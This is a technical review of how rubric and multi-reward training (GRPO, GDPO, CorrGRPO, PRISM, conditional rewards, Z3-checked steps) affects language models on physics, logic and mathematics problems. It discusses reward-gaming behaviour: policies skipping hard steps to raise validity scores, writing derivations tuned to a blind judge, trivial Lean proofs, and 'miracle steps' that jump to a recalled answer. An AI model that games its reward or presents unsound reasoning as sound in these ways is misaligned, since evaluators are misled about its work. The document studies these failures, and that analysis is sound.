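Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this effect for a different reward in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained small models without reference answers, rewarding completions that agreed with the group's most common answer, and added a bonus of at most 0.05 based on how the model's uncertainty varied along the completion. When all completions in a group agree, the weight of the bonus nearly cancels and the bonus alone determines the advantages. This did no visible harm, and one version of the bonus raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks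 by 2.08 percentage points. But when all completions agree in their setup, the shared answer may well be right, whereas the completions in the physics example have nothing in common except that they are wrong.

The effect also occurs with rewards other than rubrics. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes language models that recommend items and are rewarded according to how many of up to 40 people named the same item. If only one completion in a group recommends an item that anyone named, it gets the same advantage whether one person named that item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged, but another, which used a different model and controlled for length, went well. The paper presents this amplification as a worst case.

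A control experiment in the physics study gives an idea of how bad the worst case can be. The models received an attention reward on top of the accuracy reward. To test the attention reward, Lilienthal and colleagues added random noise to the attention maps before scoring them. With enough noise, the attention reward no longer depended on anything the model did.

| Noise level | PhyX | MMMU | SciBench |
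|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Accuracy fell by about half or more on all three benchmarks, even though the accuracy reward stayed in place throughout. A plausible explanation is that in groups where every completion was wrong, the rewards differed mainly because of the noise, which GRPO would have turned into full-strength updates in random directions. The principle and unit scores are not noise, and whether they help depends on how closely they correlate with correct answers.

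### How closely the criteria track the answer

Lilienthal and colleagues also measured this connection. The table shows how often a completion was correct when it met a criterion and when it did not. "Correct" includes answers with half credit, and "reasoning" counts as met if the judge gave it at least half credit. The correlations compare completions of the same problem, so they do not just reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

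| Model | Criterion | Correct if met | Correct if not met | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | Principle | 8.0% | 0.9% | 0.26 |
| Molmo | Unit | 7.7% | 4.3% | 0.24 |
| Molmo | Reasoning | 10.3% | 0.5% | 0.64 |
| Gemma | Principle | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0.42 |
| Gemma | Unit | 18.3% | 9.2% | 0.35 |
| Gemma | Reasoning | 23.3% | 0.5% | 0.72 |

A completion with the wrong principle is almost never correct, but 92% of Molmo's completions with the right principle were also wrong. As a rough estimate from these percentages, about 6.6% of completions should be correct when 80% have the right principle, and about 7.3% when 90% do. The same calculation for the rise in the unit score gives a gain of about half a percentage point. Gains of this size would be hard to see in the training curves. These estimates are also generous, because they assume that learning to name the right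 law improves the rest of the solution.

Reasoning has a much stronger connection with correctness, so a higher reasoning score might bring more right answers. But some of that connection comes from the grading. The judge is told to withhold full credit for correctness when the reasoning is wrong, which ties the two scores together. Producing all the scores in a single request might also tie them together, because a judge that has found the answer wrong may then give the derivation a lower score. Researchers on human grading call this the halo effect.

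*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 language models as essay graders. When a model scored all aspects of an essay in a single request, a common impression influenced the scores, and asking about each aspect separately cut this halo effect in half. The effect was not clearly larger than in trained human graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also tried both methods, on nine sets of human-graded material, and reached the same main conclusions with each. Neither experiment involved physics derivations, so it remains unclear how much of the 0.64 and 0.72 is due to the halo effect. The effect cannot explain all of it, because Molmo's reasoning score rose by 0.12 while its correctness did not change.

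That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning, as this judge scores it, leads to better answers. Perhaps Molmo improved parts of its derivations that weren't causing its wrong answers, such as setting out the equations, but still misread the images. Or perhaps it learned to write derivations that get high scores from a judge that can't see the question. Telling these possibilities apart would require reading the derivations alongside the problems.

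### Model size or rare right answers

The new results do not fit well with Lilienthal and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the first model was too small for such a complex reward. Molmo has about three times as many effective parameters as Gemma, yet Molmo was the one that did worse with the rubric.

The results fit better with the explanation that right answers were too rare to guide training. Molmo's correctness score was about 0.06, well below Gemma's, and correctness gave a signal in fewer of Molmo's groups. If the rarity of right answers is why rubric rewards lower accuracy, Molmo should have lost more accuracy than Gemma, and it did.

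Two models are too few to settle the question, especially since they also differ in their prompts, batch sizes and earlier training. If Molmo's deficit comes mostly from one collapsed run, then instability is part of the explanation, though not because of model size. It would help to train Molmo with each reward, using the same prompt, on easier problems where most groups contain a right answer. If the scarcity of right answers is the cause, the rubric's disadvantage should shrink or disappear.

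Gemma's tie limits this explanation. The rubric raised the share of groups with a signal from 39% to 95%, and most of the extra updates came from groups where correctness did not vary. Those updates apparently did little harm to accuracy, but did not improve it.

Changing the training algorithm would also test the explanation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants that treat the standard deviation differently. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. That would not help here, because a rubric gives unequal rewards even when every answer is wrong. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the all-wrong group above would be only ±0.075, compared with ±0.5 in the group with four right answers.

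## What happens when several rewards are added together

The physics rubric adds its weighted criteria into one number, and GRPO then normalises that number within each group. Most experiments with several rewards work this way. In 2026 several research teams changed this arithmetic while keeping the rewards the same, and the change alone sometimes determined which reward a model learned.

### Different scores, same advantage

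Adding rewards before normalising them discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO*. The table shows an invented group of four completions with two rewards, one for the right answer and one for the right format.

| Completion | Answer | Format | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
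| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Only A has the right answer, but A, B and C have the same total, so GRPO reinforces all three equally.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. For the answer reward, A has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. For the format reward, B and C have +1, and A and D have −1. The sums are 0.73 for A and 0.42 for B and C, so the right answer now has the highest advantage. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards, but this doesn't change their order within a group.

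Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of a difference. Suppose a group has two completions, and one of them meets neither criterion. GRPO gives the other an advantage of 1 whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO gives it 1 in one case and 2 in the other. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because it uses the other version of the standard deviation.)

Normalising each reward separately can still leave no learning signal. Liu and colleagues give an example with three completions that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every completion zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper says its advantages would be non-zero. They are non-zero for each reward alone, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added.

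The same loss occurs with graded scores. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to caption images with rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. GRPO gives captions with the same total reward the same advantage, even if their scores on the three differ. The paper instead normalises each reward separately and reports better captions.

Losing this information is acceptable if the designer values the right format as much as the right answer, because A and B then deserve the same reward. Usually the designer values the answer more, and the obvious remedy is to give it more weight. Liu and colleagues also tried this in their experiments on mathematics.

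### GDPO on mathematics problems

These experiments used three models that could already reason well: DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained them for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 completions per question. Each response received a reward of 1 if its answer was right and another reward of 1 if it was at most 4,000 tokens long. The two rewards conflict because hard problems often need long solutions. Before training, the 1.5B model exceeded the limit on 91.5% of its attempts at AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

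Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5B model learned the easy reward, length, first. It reached nearly a full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. It kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps and the longest responses grew sharply, which Liu and colleagues describe as a partial collapse.

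| Accuracy on AIME | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on AIME with every model, but neither method improved on the starting point. The models did learn to give shorter responses, and after GDPO the 1.5B model exceeded the length limit on only 6.5% of attempts. Across all three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO's advantage was clearest on the 1.5B model, where it was more accurate in all five comparisons and GRPO's training partly collapsed. The mathematics results seem to come from one training run per method, so it is unclear how often that collapse would recur.

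### Strengthening the easy criterion

When rewards are added before normalisation, a criterion's influence within a group depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Normalising each criterion separately sets every standard deviation to 1, so a criterion's influence depends only on its weight. This gives more influence to any criterion whose scores vary little, which happens when almost all or almost none of the completions meet it.

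The physics weights are 0.50 for the answer and 0.10 for the unit. In a group of eight completions where one has the right answer and four have the right unit, the weighted standard deviations are 0.165 and 0.050, so the answer has 3.3 times the influence of the unit. Separate normalisation raises this ratio to 5. If four completions have the right answer and seven have the right unit, the weighted standard deviations are 0.250 and 0.033. The ratio is then 7.6, and separate normalisation lowers it to 5, which gives the unit, the easier criterion, more influence relative to the answer.

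With equal weights, separate normalisation can even rank a right answer below wrong ones:

| Completion | Answer | Format | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| F | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| G | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| H | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

F is the only completion with a format error, and a rare failure gets a large negative advantage. GDPO therefore discourages F, which has the right answer, more strongly than the two completions with wrong answers.

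Something like this may have happened in a test by Liang, Zhong and colleagues in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026). They trained models to call software tools, first rewarding only correctness, then adding a reward for format, then one for length. Under GDPO, correctness dropped clearly as they added rewards. Under GRPO with a plain sum, correctness stayed fairly stable, but the model learned format and length less well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, also lists four variants of separate normalisation that failed to beat a baseline with a single combined reward. It attributes this to the extra rewards diluting the signal from correctness. This is weak evidence, since one of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable.

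### Rewards that rise and fall together

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) start from what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances:

$$\text{Var}(R_1 + R_2) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards and $\rho$ is their correlation. If the rewards are positively correlated, their total varies more, and GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. Suppose two criteria are worth one point each, and half of a group meets each one. If the same completions meet both, the standard deviation of the total is 1, and a completion that meets both has an advantage of 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantage is 1.41. So GRPO already makes smaller updates when two rewards duplicate each other.

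However, rewards with a large range dominate this adjustment. In one of their examples, two small rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while a third, nearly unrelated reward accounts for 91% of the variance. The close relation between the small rewards then hardly affects the size of the update. CorrGRPO leaves the $\sigma$ terms out of the divisor and keeps only the correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\text{total reward}_i - \text{average total}}{\sqrt{\text{sum of all pairwise correlations}}}$$

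The sum includes each varying reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. If two rewards are identical, the sum is 4 and the divisor is 2, so counting the same reward twice does not double the advantage.

CorrGRPO changes only how strongly each group counts. Within a group, the advantages keep the same order and proportions as under GRPO, so it can't distinguish A from B in the first table. It can also produce very large advantages when two rewards are perfectly opposed and have different weights. For example, if four completions have the right answer and the wrong unit, and four have the wrong answer and the right unit, the correlations sum to zero. With the weights from the physics rubric and the small constant in the printed code, the advantages would be about ±200, so an implementation would need a cap.

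Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards for qualities such as running without errors, passing all tests and resembling a reference solution. The table shows the average share of problems the models solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
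| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO's largest gain over GRPO was on the test problems most like the training problems, where the 7B model solved 55 of 228 after CorrGRPO and 36 after GRPO. CorrGRPO also gave better results on average at calling tools, and in most comparisons at resisting malicious instructions while still doing the user's work.

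GDPO scored about the same as GRPO on code except at 7B, so its gains in mathematics did not carry over reliably. CorrGRPO's gains are more certain than their cause. Every weight in the code experiment was below 1, which generally makes CorrGRPO's advantages smaller than GRPO's. Hu and colleagues also found that their models' outputs often stayed more varied during training. Smaller updates could partly explain both the gains and the variety, and running GRPO with its advantages scaled down by a constant would test this.

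### Training a separate policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues argue that all of these methods are flawed because they reduce the rewards to one number per completion, whether researchers normalise before or after adding. Conflicting preferences are then traded off within the same update, so the model satisfies each one less well than it could.

An alternative, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy to produce responses that fail on any of them. To choose the next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores for each possible token and subtracts a share of the negative policy's scores. Changing the weights after training can shift the balance between, say, correctness and format without retraining.

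To save memory, the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. All the positive policies update the shared model, so their gradients can still conflict there. Each added reward also requires another branch of computation for every token.

On science questions, PRISM mainly improved the format of responses. Liang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The model used the right format in 81.3% of responses after PRISM and 26.3% after GDPO. Its accuracy was 33.0% after PRISM and 28.4% after GDPO, a difference of 21 questions out of 448. With Qwen2.5-3B, all three methods lowered GPQA accuracy, from 33.9% before training to 31.9% with PRISM and 29.9% with both GRPO and GDPO.

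To test the central idea in tool calling, Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one. Accuracy on the benchmark's own measure fell from 53.5% to 52.6%, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. This supports separating the policies, but the effect is small.

### Credit only for right answers

A simpler way to prioritize correct answers is to give credit for an easy criterion only when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues compared this method with changing the weight of the length reward. The table shows the 7B model's average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

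| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 1.00 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
| For any short response | 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |
| Only if the answer is right | 1.00 | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| Only if the answer is right | 0.25 | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.25 had little effect when wrong answers could still earn that reward. The weight mattered more when only correct answers could earn it. At a weight of 0.25, adding this condition raised accuracy by nearly two points with either GRPO or GDPO, whereas switching from GRPO to GDPO raised it by only about half a point. Some of the gain came with longer responses, which a designer who puts correctness first would accept.

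*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) supports giving the added reward only for right answers, with evidence from a reward closer to a rubric criterion. A reward model scored the strategy of each mathematical solution. When wrong answers could also earn the strategy score, accuracy peaked after two passes through the training data and fell during the third. This decline did not occur when only right answers could earn it. The average benefit was around one percentage point, and it was greatest on the hardest problems.

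Rewarding brevity only in correct answers does not always make training safe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with various rewards for short responses. When the reward penalised the length of every response, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. When only correct answers earned a bonus for being short, one run ended at 84.4%, but another with the same reward collapsed to 59.6%. If every completion in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO amplifies even slight differences.

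Lee and colleagues also report that training collapsed when they added a length penalty, weighted at only 0.01, for wrong answers. This result is harder to interpret because the printed formula penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the paper's text describes.

### When right answers are rare

The clearest test of how adding rewards together works when agents often fail comes from a text-based simulation of household tasks. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small extra reward, weighted at 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model towards the end of training.

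| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Same, with each reward normalised separately | 31.2% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% |

In groups where every attempt failed, the attempts differed mainly in their predictions, and GRPO scaled these small differences up into full-sized advantages. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, so they failed more often and produced more of these groups. By the end, they predicted perfectly but completed almost nothing. Reducing the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse.

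Removing GRPO's usual division prevented the damage, but the prediction reward still brought no benefit. Separate normalisation prevented the collapse, though a second run also ended below the baseline, at 42.2%. Most of the other rows come from a single run each, but the fall to 1% is far too large to be noise, and the same collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the division.

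When Liu and colleagues removed the division in a tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the required format. None of its test responses had the right format, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO. The format reward probably contributed too little to the total, since it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

The next table applies each method to two groups of eight completions, using the physics weights of 0.50 for the answer and 0.15 for the principle. In one group, four answers are right and the completions are otherwise equal. In the other, every answer is wrong, but four completions have the right principle.

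| Method | Four right answers | All wrong, four right principles |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | ±1.00 | ±1.00 |
| Add, without dividing | ±0.25 | ±0.075 |
| Normalise separately, then apply weights (GDPO, before rescaling the batch) | ±0.50 | ±0.15 |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.25 | ±0.075 |
| Credit for the principle only with a right answer, under GRPO | ±1.00 | 0 |

GDPO, CorrGRPO and adding without division all keep the advantage for a right principle at 30% of the advantage for a right answer, whereas GRPO makes the two equal. But GDPO still amplifies rare events. If only one of the eight wrong completions has the right principle, or the judge mistakenly credits one, its advantage is 0.15 × 2.65 = 0.40, close to the 0.50 for a right answer in the evenly split group. Without division, these two advantages would be 0.13 and 0.25.

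When all eight answers in a group are wrong, none of these methods gives the policy any signal about correctness. They only determine how much it learns from the other criteria. Separate policies don't solve this either, because the policy for correctness still has no right answer to learn from. The conditional reward produces no update in such a group, which is safe but gives up the partial signal that makes rubrics attractive on hard problems. When some answers are right, the rubric is still useful under the conditional reward, because a right answer with a sound derivation earns more than one reached through flawed reasoning.

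In the physics study, a conditional rubric would have cut the share of Molmo's groups with a training signal from 89% to not much more than 28%. It is unknown whether the model would have answered more questions correctly, because none of the experiments that combined rewards in other ways used the physics problems or rubric. Most of those experiments also started from models that, unlike Molmo, were not nearly always wrong. For example, the mathematics models in the GDPO experiments already solved between 52% and 72% of the benchmark problems on average, so their groups contained right answers far more often than Molmo's did.

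## Logic problems: criteria a program can check and criteria it cannot

In the physics experiments, a language model had to judge the derivations. On logic problems, a program can check whether each step follows from the premises, so a reward for good reasoning doesn't need a judge. *Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference (not Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*), describes a rubric with three criteria that a program can score and two that need judgment. The best version of the reward raised a small model's accuracy, but training lowered the scores on the judged criteria.

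### How a solver checks a step

The problems came from FOLIO, which people wrote by hand, and ProntoQA, which a program generated from templates. The model reads some premises and a claim, and has to say whether the claim is true, false or unknown. ProntoQA uses invented words, so that knowledge of the world is no help. A problem in that style might have these premises:

1. Every wumpus is a dumpus.
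2. Every dumpus is cold.
3. Every rompus is shy.
4. Max is a wumpus.

The claim "Max is cold" is true, because Max is a wumpus, therefore a dumpus, and therefore cold. The claim "Max is shy" is unknown, because the premises neither prove nor disprove it.

Z3, the solver used in this experiment, takes a logical formula and searches for a situation in which the formula is true (*Sequent-Prover*, 2026). If one exists, the formula is satisfiable. To check the step "Max is a dumpus", a program gives Z3 the premises and the opposite of the step, "Max is not a dumpus". No situation makes all of these true, so the step must follow from the premises. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the premises and the step to be satisfiable together. Without this condition, contradictory premises would make every step valid.

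The same test can determine the final answer. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) describes running Z3 twice on a ProntoQA problem, once with the claim and once with its negation.

| Claim | Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max is cold | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | True |
| Max is not cold | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | False |
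| Max is shy | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unknown |

(Z3 can also return "unknown" itself, but this only means that it ran out of time or that its method could not decide.)

Z3 works on formulas, so something has to translate the English first, and the check is only as reliable as the translation. Text written from templates is easy to translate, but ordinary prose often leaves assumptions unstated. *Training LLMs with LogicReward for Faithful and Rigorous Reasoning* (2025) describes a translation method that tries to fill them in. In the experiments of Ali and colleagues, the policy translates the premises itself and receives a lower reward if the translation is contradictory or does not lead to a unique answer. This catches some errors, but a mistranslated clue can still produce a consistent puzzle whose only solution is wrong.

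### The five criteria

The table lists the criteria in *Rubric as Reward*, with invented examples of how a response to the Max problem could fail each one.

| Criterion | Scored by | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Program | Answering "unknown" to "Max is cold" |
| Step validity | Z3 | "Max is a dumpus, so Max is shy" |
| Format | Program | Leaving out the required markers |
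| Use of premises | Judgment | Never mentioning that Max is a wumpus |
| Completeness | Judgment | Jumping straight to "Max is cold" |

The judged criteria cover weaknesses that a validity check can miss. If Z3 tests each step against all the premises, "Max is cold" passes even when it is the only step, because it follows from them. A response that repeats the first premise five times also passes, because every step is valid.

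A program can catch some of this too. Ali and colleagues give credit for a step only if it is new, meaning that it neither restates a premise nor already follows from the earlier steps. They also penalise contradictions. Across the four models they trained, their reward beat the strongest answer-only baseline by up to 15.4 percentage points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, and by up to 11.4 points on AR-LSAT, which has questions from a law school admission test. However, a jump straight to the conclusion is valid and new, so their novelty test does not measure completeness.

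### A gain of eleven problems

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO under five rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems. The rubric of program-checked criteria gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, 6.6 points above the baseline. It also gave the most balanced results across true, false and unknown problems.

These percentages correspond to 86 and 75 right answers, a gain of 11. Each score has a standard error of about 3.9 points. If the two scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 22% of the time. But both models answered the same problems, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed. If training corrected 18 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. If it corrected 30 and made 19 wrong, the gain would still be 11, but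 chance alone would produce it about 15% of the time.

Picking the best of five rewards also inflates the result. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would average about 4.5 points above the mean of the five. The real inflation is probably smaller, because models trained from the same starting point tend to get the same problems right.

In another experiment with the same model and the same two collections, *Logic-Verified GRPO* compares an answer-only reward with one that gives partial credit for each step that passes Z3's check. Both rewards raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points over the untrained model. If the two experiments had similar baselines and test problems, rewarding answers alone worked at least as well as the best rubric.

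The two rewards in that experiment differed more on problems whose answer is "unknown". The untrained model got 41.7% of these right. After training, it got 55.6% right with checked steps and 38.9% with the answer-only reward. The smallest number of problems that fits all three percentages is 36, which would mean 15, 20 and 14 right answers. In that case, the model got five more problems right after training with checked steps and one fewer with the answer-only reward, so the apparent decline means very little.

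There is still good reason to expect some benefit. When the answer is "unknown", any argument that the claim is true must contain an invalid step. A rubric that checks steps takes away credit for both that step and the wrong answer, while an answer-only reward treats the response like any other wrong guess. Guessing matters here because a model that picks one of the three answers at random is right a third of the time.

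Not every checker can confirm an "unknown" answer. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs. Its models write one argument for the claim, one against it, and one that the premises don't decide it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two, but the third gets no proof reward because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. On small problems, Z3 can confirm an "unknown" answer by finding two situations that fit the premises, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

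The method also gives each argument its own reward, which the algorithm normalises separately and applies only to that argument's tokens, on top of a shared advantage for the answer and format. A faulty proof can therefore lower the probability of its own tokens without penalising the rest of the response equally. Averaged over six benchmarks, the models beat the strongest baselines by 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.4 for Qwen3-4B and 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this gain may not come from training, because the models could also use Lean's error messages to repair a rejected proof up to three times during the test.

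### The optimization tax

In *Rubric as Reward*, models with almost the same accuracy had clearly different scores on the five reasoning criteria. Training tended to raise scores on the criteria that a program can check and lower scores on the judged ones, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Accuracy rose while some aspects of the reasoning got worse, whereas in the physics study, scores on the secondary criteria improved for two of the three models without a matching gain in accuracy.

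A reward for valid steps could cause this directly. Suppose the validity score is the share of steps that pass the check. A derivation with three valid steps and one invalid step scores 0.75. If the model leaves out the invalid step, the score rises to 1, although the derivation now has a gap. The hardest steps are the most likely to fail, so a policy could learn to raise its validity score by writing short, incomplete derivations that skip the difficult part.

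A decline in scores on the judged criteria is not very surprising if the reward left those criteria out, because the policy lost no reward by neglecting them. A decline would be more worrying if the reward included them.

Some of the decline may come from how the judge scores derivations rather than from worse reasoning. The Max problem has a premise about rompuses that a good derivation should ignore. If a judge gives higher scores for using more of the premises, a model that learns to drop irrelevant ones will score lower on that criterion. A judge may also prefer a wordy explanation to a terse one that proves the same thing. To tell whether the reasoning got worse, people would have to read the derivations and check whether the missing material was needed.

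### When checking steps improves the judged reasoning

In a larger experiment, rewarding steps that a program had verified greatly improved a judge's assessment of the reasoning. Chen, Zhou and Zhang nearly doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by rewarding only correct answers, but most of its derivations were still invalid. They also trained the same model with a reward for verified steps. The model wrote each step as a short record containing the conclusion, the logical rule and the premises or earlier steps it depended on. A prover then checked each record.

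The reward was 1.0 if the answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was right but some step failed, 0.1 if the answer was wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four completions in a group receive 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.425, so the two completions with right answers and a failed step each have an advantage of −0.37 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Under the answer-only reward, all three completions with right answers would have an advantage of 0.58.

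The researchers also had the model write complete proofs in Lean. The table shows the results on the hard test problems and on 128 extra problems that are even harder. GPT-oss 120B judged whether the derivations were valid.

| Training | Test set | Right answer | Right answer and valid derivation | Share of right answers with a valid derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Hard | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
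| Complete Lean proofs | Hard | 92.3% | 33.1% | 36% |
| Checked step records | Hard | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |
| Answer only | Extra | 87.0% | 11.9% | 14% |
| Complete Lean proofs | Extra | 83.2% | 10.5% | 13% |
| Checked step records | Extra | 91.9% | 56.1% | 61% |

The reward for checked records made little difference to accuracy on the hard set, where there was not much room for improvement, but it more than tripled the share of right answers with a valid derivation. Rewarding complete Lean proofs worked less well because the model could rarely write them. Only 13.8% of its responses to the hard problems earned the full reward, and the proofs that passed often consisted of a single command that had little to do with the written reasoning.

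The improvement also appeared on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers trained on puzzles with three to seven people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. With eight people, the share of responses with both a right answer and a valid derivation rose from 47.9% under the answer-only reward to 80.9%, and accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.4%.

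The judge played no part in the training reward, so the policy could not have learned the judge's preferences from that reward. But the two policies wrote in different formats, and a judge may find numbered records easier to follow than free text and may find fewer faults in them. Testing the untrained model with the record format would show how much of the difference comes from the format alone. The prover checks only the formal conclusions, so a record can pass even if the English explanation beside it is wrong.

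The record format may have prevented some of the shortcuts that a simple validity check allows. Each step had to cite the premises or earlier steps it depended on, up to four in total, and the last conclusion had to match the claim. A policy therefore could not omit a needed step without breaking the chain, or draw the conclusion from five or more premises at once. These rules let a program check part of completeness and part of premise use. The judge assessed only validity, so this experiment does not rule out a decline in other qualities. The experiment also excluded problems whose answer is "uncertain", which a model cannot settle by proving the claim or its opposite.

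*Rubric as Reward* finally claims that splitting the program-checked signals into separate criteria works better than combining them into one composite score. If both versions had added the same scores with the same weights, GRPO would have computed the same advantages. The composite must therefore have combined or weighted the scores differently, and that difference could explain the result as well as the splitting does. The evidence is also thin, because the best rubric was only 11 problems ahead of the baseline, and any composite that beat the baseline trailed the best rubric by even less. The reward for checked records is also a composite, and it gives the same penalty for one failed step as for ten, yet it produced the largest improvement in judged reasoning among these logic experiments.

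## Mathematics: marking the derivation instead of the answer

A prover can check a derivation only if the policy writes its steps in a formal notation. Solutions to competition mathematics are usually prose mixed with formulas, so a language model has to judge them. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues trained a small model to mark whole solutions out of ten against a rubric for each problem, and used the mark as the reward instead of checking the final answer. This policy got more answers right than one rewarded only for correct final answers, and more of its solutions were sound. The size of the improvement in soundness depends heavily on how it is measured.

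### Six kinds of false positive

Yuan and colleagues sort false positives into six kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing a few small values, then declaring that there are no other solutions |
| Outcome irrelevance | Getting a sign wrong when the question asks only for the absolute value |
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a maximum occurs where all the variables are equal |
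| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Miracle steps | Deriving x = −827 and writing x = 73, the right answer, on the next line |

Some wrong solutions match the correct answer by coincidence because of how competitions ask for it. If a probability is m/n and the question asks for m + n, a solver who gets 9/20 instead of 7/22 still answers 29.

The policy trained on answers alone also reached a correct answer through a coincidence that is harder to spot. In this problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The policy counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return a point to where it was.

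These errors differ in severity. If a solution divides by x without ruling out zero, one extra line can repair it. A miracle step is more serious because the solution has no derivation of the answer to repair.

### Recalled answers

Miracle steps look as if the model already had the answer before writing the derivation. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had the model guess answers without a derivation. The right answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other false positives.

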